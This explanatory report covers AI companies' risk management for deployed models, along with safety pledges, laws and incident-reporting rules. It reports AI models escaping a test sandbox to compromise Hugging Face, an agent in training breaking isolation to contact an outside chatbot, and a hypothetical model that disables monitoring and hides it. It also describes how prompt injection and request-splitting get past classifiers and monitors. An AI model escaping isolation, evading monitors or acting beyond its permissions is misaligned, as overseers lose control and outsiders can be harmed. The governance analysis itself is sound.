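# How AI companies manage the risks of deployed systems, and how practice compares with their promises

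## What managing a deployed AI system involves

A deployed AI system is a model inside a product that people outside the company can use, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, or a shop's help desk that runs on another firm's model. Managing its risks means making harm from that use less likely or less severe, and dealing with the harm that happens anyway. Companies write rules for customers, train models to refuse some requests, screen messages, search stored conversations for abuse, close accounts, and fix faults.

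*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows international standards in dividing risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Roughly, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept, lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad each event would be, compares the estimates with its limit, and reduces the risk until it is within that limit. Listing what could go wrong is especially hard for "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, because a model that can attempt almost any task can be misused in many ways. The paper notes that most organisations do not list these misuses systematically. Companies therefore learn a good deal about a system's risks only after release, from what people do with it.

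### Developer, deployer and user

A developer trains a model. A deployer puts a model, its own or another company's, into a product. A user sends requests to that product. One company can hold two of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains its GPT models and also runs ChatGPT, whereas a bank that builds a help desk on Claude is only a deployer, and Anthropic is the developer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, adds a fourth role, the "inference provider", which hosts and runs models. This role matters for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, because the developer can see how such a model is used only when it hosts the model itself.

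| Role | What it can see | What it can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Test results and, if it hosts the model, the messages and answers it stores | The model, its classifiers, the usage policy, a customer's access |
| Deployer | Its own customers, their accounts and the purpose of the product | The model's standing instructions, the product's design, extra filters, who may use it |
| User | Their own conversations | What they ask and what they do with the answer |

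No party in the table has complete information. A developer may detect a dangerous request that arrives through a deployer's product but not know who sent it. Anthropic advises deployers to store an identifier with each call to the model and to consider giving each user an ID, so that they can find the violating text and act against the user who sent it. A deployer without these records can do little when Anthropic reports a violation, and Anthropic reserves the right to suspend the deployer's own access.

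### Where harm starts

Some users cause harm on purpose. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company banned a cluster of Russian accounts that had used ChatGPT to promote a supposed Israel-based expert community and its index praising Russia.

A vulnerable user can also come to harm when nobody in the conversation intends it. In tests for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen parent-linked accounts, and no alert reached the parent. No child was harmed in the tests, but they show that a safeguard for vulnerable users can fail.

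Faulty output is a separate problem because the user may be asking an ordinary question. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes an example from the 2024 US election. Anthropic and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, examined when Claude might give voters outdated information, and Anthropic then added a banner that pointed them to authoritative sources.

The newest source of risk is unwanted action by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test of their hacking ability and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI, nobody had instructed them to target it. The models were in internal testing with reduced safeguards and had not been deployed, but the incident suggests that deployed agents could act in similar ways.

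Which remedy can work depends largely on where the harm comes from. Closing an account hampers a propagandist but doesn't help a teenager in distress, and a refusal doesn't correct a wrong polling date. The categories overlap, most awkwardly in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will process, such as a web page, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes.

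### The path of one message

Suppose a user asks a chatbot hosted on the company's own computers to write a program that collects passwords from other people's machines.

A usage policy sets rules for using the system before anyone sends a request. Anthropic's has rules on child safety, election integrity and cybersecurity, and more detailed guidance for fields such as healthcare and finance. The policy defines what later safeguards should look for, but it blocks nothing by itself. The line between acceptable and prohibited use is often hard to draw. For example, a security consultant with a client's permission may want nearly the same program as a thief. The policy also covers conduct that never appears in a message, such as what the user later does with an innocent-looking answer.

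Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. They give it examples of refusals and reward the answers preferred by human raters, or by other AI systems working from written principles. Unlike a filter, a model trained this way can answer part of a question. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to discuss violence for historical or educational purposes while leaving out operational detail. However, refusal training changes a model's behaviour without removing its abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges in a report on safeguards that users can get past this training by rewording a request or splitting it into steps, and that a few dozen harmful examples in later training can undo it. Too much refusal training, on the other hand, produces a model that declines ordinary medical questions.

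A classifier can score a request before the model answers. Because it is a separate program, it may still flag wording that persuades the model to comply. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each for a different kind of harm. When one flags a request, the company can add instructions that steer the model's response, and it stops the response only in a narrow set of cases. Anthropic also compares hashes (digital fingerprints) of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. This method identifies known images directly but cannot detect new ones.

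A classifier that checks the model's answer can catch what the request concealed. If a user calls a password collector a "browser backup tool", the request looks harmless, but the code still collects passwords. Some classifiers score an answer while the model is still producing it and can cut it off partway. The Frontier Model Forum also describes probes, small classifiers that work on the model's internal calculations and may pick up a problem when the request and answer both look harmless. Users can defeat most of these checks by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces and requesting them on different days or from different accounts.

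A company needs stored logs to find dispersed misuse. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days for customers who use its models through its programming interface. These logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the developer does not store their conversations. Even with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and legally required reports. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes a newer arrangement in which the customer keeps the logs and Anthropic runs the detection without human review by its employees.

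Some monitoring happens later, using logs of past interactions. Anthropic uses what it calls hierarchical summarization, in which software summarizes each interaction and then analyses the summaries together for signs that an account is being misused. An influence operation, for example, may consist entirely of ordinary requests for social media posts that look suspicious only when viewed together. Investigators at Anthropic also compare account activity with normal patterns and watch the forums where hackers trade advice. By the time this monitoring detects misuse, the user already has the answers.

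Human reviewers handle the cases that software cannot settle. At OpenAI, trained staff examine a flagged conversation along with its context and the user's behaviour over time. They may find a violation or a sign of coming violence, send the case on for closer review, or dismiss it. A person can often tell a novelist writing about a shooting from someone planning one, while an automated score may reflect only that both wrote about a shooting. But human review is slow and hard to expand, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, and it means that strangers read private conversations.

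Enforcement acts on the user instead of the message. A user can reword a refused request in seconds, but one who loses their account has to get a new one. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, limits on sharing, and restricting or ending access. Users who think the company has made a mistake can appeal. For violent misuse, OpenAI also aims to ban the person's other accounts and detect new ones. In a few cases it also tells the police.

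### The layered design

Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, applies it to a model's whole life. A Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists four layers: alignment (getting the model itself to behave as its developer intends), security and isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring and response. How much OpenAI relies on each layer depends on the stage. During research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust the model's alignment. Employees then use the model with access to the internet and company systems, which makes isolation less effective. After public release OpenAI relies mainly on alignment, classifiers and investigation after the fact. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a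 safety review before the model enters each new stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

The Frontier Model Forum divides the same work into five kinds of measure, two of which apply before a user sends any message. Capability limitation means trying to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, for instance by filtering its training data. Access control means restricting who may use which abilities. For example, OpenAI reserves stronger models for vetted specialists through its Daybreak programme for cyber defence and its Rosalind programme for the life sciences. The other three kinds are behavioural alignment, detection and intervention, and help for outside defenders such as governments.

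The stack gives less protection when its layers miss the same requests. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten (an invented figure), one in a thousand gets through all three when the misses are unrelated, but one in ten does when the same disguise fools every layer. Real systems presumably fall somewhere between. There is some reason to worry about overlap, since a classifier can be a second copy of the model it guards. Wrongly blocked messages also add up. If three layers each stop one harmless message in a hundred and those errors are unrelated, together they stop nearly three in a hundred. The Frontier Model Forum therefore describes testing safeguards together as well as individually.

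In one case at OpenAI, monitoring worked as a second layer of protection after isolation failed. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a flaw in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that two and a half hours passed before the company stopped the job.

Both documents concentrate on extreme dangers. The Frontier Model Forum limits its report to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and highly autonomous AI. According to the November account, OpenAI's investigators look for cyber and biological misuse, attempts to copy the company's models, and misbehaviour by the models. Neither document covers how a company handles a suicidal user or a wrong answer about medication.

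### The people who do it

Anthropic says its Safeguards group includes specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. OpenAI refers to integrity and safety teams and trained reviewers. Deployers also have their own staff for this work. For example, authorised employees at Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, review some flagged content.

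Companies publish few staffing figures. When Anthropic introduced a Safeguards Research Team in 2025, it named a leader and nine members, but that team studies new defences and is separate from the larger organisation that runs the daily ones. Neither Anthropic's description of Safeguards nor OpenAI's description of its reviewers includes a headcount. Headcounts matter because Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (fragments of text), and human review is the hardest layer to expand.

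More senior people make the decisions about release. Under OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

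### Declaration, pledge, law and practice

What governments declare, what companies pledge, what the law requires and what staff do each day can differ, though people often treat them as the same thing in public arguments about AI companies. Decisions about when to hold a model back show how they differ.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* lists nine processes for companies' safety policies. One of them includes being ready to pause development or deployment when safeguards are not in place. The document sets out what the government would like companies to do, and a company that ignores it faces no consequences.

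A pledge is a promise made by the company itself. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient. Companies have also made pledges to governments, for example at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Anthropic publishes a list of its practices alongside the pledges they are meant to fulfil.

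Laws apply whether or not a company agrees to them, and their scope often differs from that of the company's own commitments. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. This framework depends on legal thresholds for the computing power used in training, unlike the Preparedness Framework, which may also define catastrophic risk differently. A model could therefore fall under one document but not the other.

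Practice means what a company actually did. For example, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, and it delayed models that did not yet meet its safety standards, GPT-6.1 Astra among them. Outsiders know of both decisions from OpenAI's account, which EconoTimes summarised.

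## What pledges and laws ask, and how that differs from daily work

### What governments have declared

The Bletchley Declaration was the first joint statement by governments on the most capable AI models. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed it at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. They agreed that such models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm and that the companies building them have a particular responsibility to test them. The declaration set no tasks or deadlines for companies. Its main practical result was a series of further summits, where companies made their own promises.

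Three years later, on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Neither statement changes the work of people who review flagged conversations at AI companies.

### What companies have promised governments

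In July 2023 seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House, and eight more joined that September. They promised to test models before release (partly with outside experts), protect model weights from theft, let outsiders report flaws, and develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images. The commitments also covered bias and privacy, though mainly as subjects for research.

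Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They included Mistral in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in China. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to state what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Each company sets its own level, but the promise had a visible effect, since Meta and xAI both published their first frameworks after signing.

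The White House returned to voluntary promises on 29 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and have a board committee read the results. The controls should track a model's capabilities and alignment and keep it from hacking into other systems. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) noted that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitment. Trump said he would appoint about ten people to oversee it.

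The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. Developers that signed it committed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to keep the means to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. All signers committed in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but on serious incidents they only recognised the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

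Governments published different lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, and says the list was still open. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It omits Sakana AI but lists the other nine companies, which are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

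*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the US Treasury Secretary joined the discussions. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both of the autumn's agreements. Google and Meta signed only the Washington agreement, which provides for an outside auditor. The Paris Call, which Microsoft and Mistral signed, provides for outside evaluation only where appropriate.

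### The binding rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, and has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Much of the Act now applies. The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing it on 2 August 2026, according to *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026).

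The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists nine uses of AI that are illegal outright, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. The newest ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The European Parliament approved it in June 2026, along with a package of simplifications that its *AI Act* (2026) presents as help for companies trying to comply. The ban took effect on 2 December.

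The same package delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores borrowers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. They published the first standard in October 2026.

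The Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their developers until a year later. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

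The Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. Only formal standards create a legal presumption of compliance, so signing gives a company less certainty than it might expect. European Parliament Research found that the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for models.

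Unlike most pledges, the Code specifies how a company should divide up the work. It requires developers to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and independently checking that the arrangement works. Developers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on the four-way split, on the grounds that this part most needs clarification.

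Enforcement is at an early stage. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new model. All covered developers must report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

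New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) is law but doesn't apply until 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to report incidents within 72 hours, much less time than California usually allows.

Since September 2025, China has required providers to attach visible labels to AI-generated content and embed a marker in the file's metadata. An older rule, Article 14 of the 2023 measures on generative AI, requires providers that find unlawful content to remove it, retrain or adjust the model, and report it to the authorities. They must also report users who misuse the service. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, notes that the rule has no direct connection to catastrophic risks. The rule is mainly a tool for controlling information, but its requirements are much closer to a moderation team's daily work than those of California's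 law.

**Pending bills in the US Congress.** No federal law of this kind exists. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and hold developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. All three would leave stronger state laws in force.

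### What counts as a reportable incident

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes events in which an AI system nearly caused harm. Lawmakers have defined incidents more narrowly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares their definitions.

In the EU Act, a "serious incident" is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

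- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report only harm that has already happened. After learning of the event, a provider has 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other cases. Reports go to national market surveillance authorities, which also police unsafe products. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the purpose as early warning, so that authorities can spot a dangerous pattern across several companies.

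But Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. Since the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, those deadlines will have little practical effect before December 2027. Until then, the main reporting duty falls on developers of models with systemic risk. The Code of Practice gives them 2 to 15 days to report an incident, depending on its severity, with 10 days for a death. They must then update the AI Office every four weeks and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

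SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident", also in four parts. Two require a death or bodily injury, caused either by a developer losing control of a model or by an outsider stealing or tampering with its weights. Another covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law limits to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also arise from one of a short list of causes, such as help with a biological weapon. The last part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is harmed, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

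New York lawmakers first wrote a definition that depended on at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and later replaced it with California's.

### One death under several laws

Suppose a man in France takes his own life after months of talking to a general-purpose chatbot. His sister finds the conversations, including replies agreeing that his family would be better off without him, and sends them to the company.

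A death that an AI system indirectly led to meets the EU's definition of a serious incident. But Article 73 wouldn't require a report, even after 2027, because general conversation isn't among the Act's high-risk uses. If the underlying model has systemic risk, its developer probably has to tell the AI Office within 10 days. That duty depends on the developer having reason to think the model contributed to the death, and companies and families are likely to disagree about that. If a smaller firm built the chatbot on another company's model, the reporting duty belongs to the model's developer, which may never see the sister's letter.

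If the man had lived in California, SB 53 would not have required the developer to report his death. The developer did not lose control of the model in any ordinary sense, nobody touched the weights, one death is far below the catastrophic threshold, and the model did not deceive anyone at the company. The same will be true in New York from January. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, does address this kind of harm. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, starting in July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. It does not require a report on an individual death.

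In China, the provider would have to report if the conversation contained content that Chinese law forbids, whether or not anyone died. The Paris Call would add little, since the incidents it singles out for information-sharing are serious cyber incidents, failures to control an AI and other warning signs of serious harm.

The result would be reversed if a deployed model disabled its developer's monitoring and hid the fact, and the developer caught it before any damage. California could require a report within 15 days, but the event would not meet the EU's definition of a serious incident because it caused no harm.

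Whether the break-in at Hugging Face had to be reported depends on details like these. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report it under the EU Act, but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported. California's loss-of-control clause would not have applied unless someone had been hurt.

Sidhu and colleagues ask whether repeated cases of the same failure count as one incident or many, and none of the definitions they examined settles this. If one fault in a chatbot contributed to 60 deaths over a year, a regulator could count 60 small incidents or one large one. SB 53's threshold refers to a single incident, so counting the deaths separately would keep all 60 out of its catastrophic category.

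### From promise to task

Most of these texts let the company decide who does the work, so the table lists the employees who would ordinarily do each job. It includes only promises that require regular action.

| Promise or duty | Daily task | Who does it | Who can check | What follows if it is not done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it (Seoul; SB 53) | Test models against the thresholds and record each decision | Evaluation staff; managers who approve releases | Seoul: anyone who reads the framework. SB 53: California's attorney general | Seoul: criticism. SB 53: up to $1 million per violation |
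| Support outside evaluation where appropriate (Paris Call) | Give evaluators access, time and answers to questions | Research and safety staff | The evaluators, on terms the company accepts | No penalty |
| Keep the means to shut a model down (Paris Call) | Rehearse stopping or restricting models, including unreleased ones | Engineers on call | Nobody has a right to | No penalty |
| Maintain internal controls (White House, 2026) | Log what models do on company systems and follow up alerts | Security staff and internal auditors | A hired auditor and a board committee | No announced penalty |
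| Assign responsibility for risk (EU Code) | Keep an up-to-date list of who answers for each risk, and fund their work | Senior management | AI Office | Signatories lose a way of showing compliance; fines are possible under the Act |
| Report serious incidents (EU Act and Code) | Read complaints and news, judge whether the model contributed, file on time | Incident staff and lawyers | AI Office | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
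| Report critical safety incidents (SB 53) | Compare security failures and losses of control with the legal definition | Security staff and lawyers | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
| Keep systems from making sexual images without consent (EU Act) | Screen requests and images, and look for ways around the filters | Safeguards staff | The Commission and national authorities | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
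| Label AI-generated content (China) | Attach visible labels and metadata, and fix outputs that lack them | Product engineers | Cyberspace Administration of China | Orders to correct the fault, and penalties under other laws |

A legal duty to report incidents works only if the company finds out about them, so the Code requires developers to watch the press, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and deployers a clear way to report problems. This is sensible because software misses a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

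A company can make a vague promise, such as being able to shut a model down, specific enough to measure. In a Future of Life Institute survey, Z.ai said it can return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours, had tested this in the previous year, and has a named incident commander and a duty roster covering every hour of the week. An auditor could check each of these claims. The Paris Call sets no time limit and does not require companies to practise.

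### Rare catastrophes and common harms

Most pledges cover a small part of what the staff in that table handle. The Paris Call names the risks of cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI. It does not mention children, self-harm or fraud. The Seoul commitments cover severe risks, and the White House accord of 2026 covers models that become too capable or start hacking. The promises also focus more on work done before release, such as evaluations and thresholds, although the Paris Call does include monitoring and incident reports.

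The companies' own publications suggest that they had disclosed much more about ordinary abuse than about the emergencies that dominate their pledges. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic publishes figures on banned accounts, appeals, reports of child sexual abuse material and requests from police, while OpenAI's regular reports on misuse describe phishing, malware and influence campaigns. As of November 2025, the institute could find no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. This doesn't prove that the companies were unprepared, because SB 53 was not yet in force and OpenAI had told the institute that it had internal plans for AI safety incidents.

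Governments have good reasons to concentrate on catastrophes. A company can improve its fraud filters each week by learning from thousands of attempts, but it can't safely learn about biological weapons by trial and error. Fraud and child abuse are also already crimes, with police and courts to deal with them. But this focus leaves outsiders with few agreed standards for judging most of the companies' work. No pledge described here specifies how quickly a person should review a conversation flagged for suicide risk, or what share of wrongly banned users should get their accounts back. Binding rules address daily work a little more directly, through the EU's bans on manipulation and sexual images, China's duty to deal with unlawful content, and SB 243.

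### Whether pledges are worth having

Pledges are faster than laws. The White House accord came two months after the break-in that prompted much of the concern, while the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and the last of its high-risk rules will apply in August 2028. Pledges can also cover companies in different countries, as when Z.ai signed at Seoul alongside its American competitors.

Some pledges become law. At Seoul in 2024, companies voluntarily promised to publish safety frameworks, and by January 2026 California required large developers to do so. The White House accord says it may make sense to codify its steps over time. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves open important questions about governing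 frontier AI.

Critics reply that a company can sign these documents without changing what it does. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. Companies can decline to sign a pledge they dislike, and those that signed the earlier pledges kept them to very different degrees.

A pledge may also take the place of a law. Duball calls the White House accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and on which Congress is deadlocked. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center responded to the accord by arguing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

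Precise promises seem easier to turn into law. Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, so that promise was easy for California to copy into law. A promise of "robust internal controls" would be much harder to copy, because a legislature would first have to define them.

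## Writing usage rules and deciding whether to release

### From a principle to a rule

The principle "do not enable violence" is too vague for a reviewer to apply to a real conversation, even though almost everyone accepts it. Boxing coaches, war historians and thriller writers, for example, all ask how people get hurt. Before reviewers can apply the principle, the company has to decide which violence it means, how much help counts as enabling it, and how sure a reviewer must be before acting.

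The usage policy settles part of this by naming banned conduct, such as threatening someone or designing a weapon. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds everyone who sends input to its models, including people who use Claude inside another company's product. Whoever drafts such a policy must decide how to treat lawful force, because a flat ban on help with weapons would cover a hunter asking about rifle sights as well as a man planning a shooting.

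A behaviour document describes how the model should respond. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it last updated on 29 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Safety* news page. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. A usage policy can simply prohibit a use, but the model has to reply with something, so the behaviour document must also describe good answers. For violence, those answers might include explaining how a medieval siege worked, declining to calculate an explosive charge, and responding to an angry threat by asking what happened.

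Staff then label examples, which they use to train classifiers and new reviewers. The ones below are invented.

| Request | Label | What decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How did the Sarajevo assassins get close to the archduke in 1914? | Answer | The method is of no use today |
| Write a scene in which a villain poisons his rival | Answer, without a real dose or supplier | The scene works without them |
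| "I'll kill my brother, he ate my leftovers" | Answer | It is a figure of speech |
| Which door locks give way to a crowbar? | Answer | Most people who ask are buying a lock |
| The same question, after an hour of messages about an ex-partner's new address | Refuse and send to a reviewer | The earlier messages suggest a target |

The last two requests use the same words, so the label has to depend on the whole conversation. Trained labelers will still disagree about some cases. The company can let a majority decide, ask a senior colleague, or leave disputed examples out. Leaving them out gives cleaner data, but then the classifier isn't trained on the cases people find hardest.

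Reviewer instructions turn the labels into a procedure. For example, reviewers might have to escalate a conversation that names a target and includes either a method or a time. If "target" means only a named person, they would miss someone who plans to attack a shopping centre, but if it also includes places, they will escalate many screenwriters' conversations about fictional attacks. Which mistake the company accepts should depend on what happens after escalation, since a mistaken warning does much less damage than a mistaken call to the police.

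### How three policies differ

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all ban help with terrorism, child sexual abuse and malicious hacking. Their policies differ more on borderline uses. Google's December 2024 policy allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. A reviewer can therefore approve the poisoning scene, but has to weigh the benefit against the harm without further guidance from the policy.

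OpenAI's October 2025 policy bans tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic requires deployers in fields such as healthcare, credit, employment and housing to have a qualified person check the model's recommendations before they reach the people affected. Google requires human supervision of automated decisions that could harm someone's rights in similar fields.

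OpenAI and Anthropic also have different rules on politics. OpenAI's 2025 rules ban political campaigning outright, while Anthropic's rules since September 2025 focus on deception and the targeting of voters. A volunteer who asks for help writing an honest leaflet for a council candidate would probably break OpenAI's rules but not Anthropic's.

In October 2026 Anthropic changed its policy on users who repeatedly abuse its chatbot. Harassment rules usually protect people, and neither OpenAI's 2025 rules nor Google's 2024 rules cover cruelty to the model. Such a rule is awkward to apply because a reviewer needs to know how many messages make abuse "repeated", and whether to count a user who is writing a violent scene or testing how the model reacts to insults.

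Companies also rewrite their rules as models improve. Anthropic (2025) added a section on attacks against computers and networks after its models began to power coding agents. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* explains that the company later extended the policy to cover new ways of breaking widely used encryption. A ban on breaking encryption would have had little effect when no model could do it.

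### From test results to a launch

Usage rules matter only if the company decides to offer the model. For the most capable models, that decision starts with capability tests. Testers try to draw out the most a model can do, since it may do badly only because they gave it poor tools. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared 12 companies' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that 7 included this aim.

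Staff then compare the results with the capability thresholds, of which OpenAI has two. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic training who wants to create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can create a biological threat without human involvement when connected to laboratory equipment. A Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development as well as before release.

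Some thresholds depend on a forecast. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its safety framework, has one for AI that automates AI research. One way to cross it is for progress to double in speed, plausibly because of that automation. If larger computers and better algorithms each normally bring a threefold gain in a year, together they bring a ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Few people could measure that precisely while it was happening. Benchmark scores, which METR found xAI and Magic rely on heavily, are easier to check, but they stop being informative once models reach the top of the scale.

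Next the company chooses safeguards and judges whether they are enough. There is no formula for making this judgement from test results, and competition also affects it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 left it the option of releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic used to promise to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals did. Since February 2026 it has separated the measures it plans to take alone from those it recommends to the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following the industry recommendations on its own.

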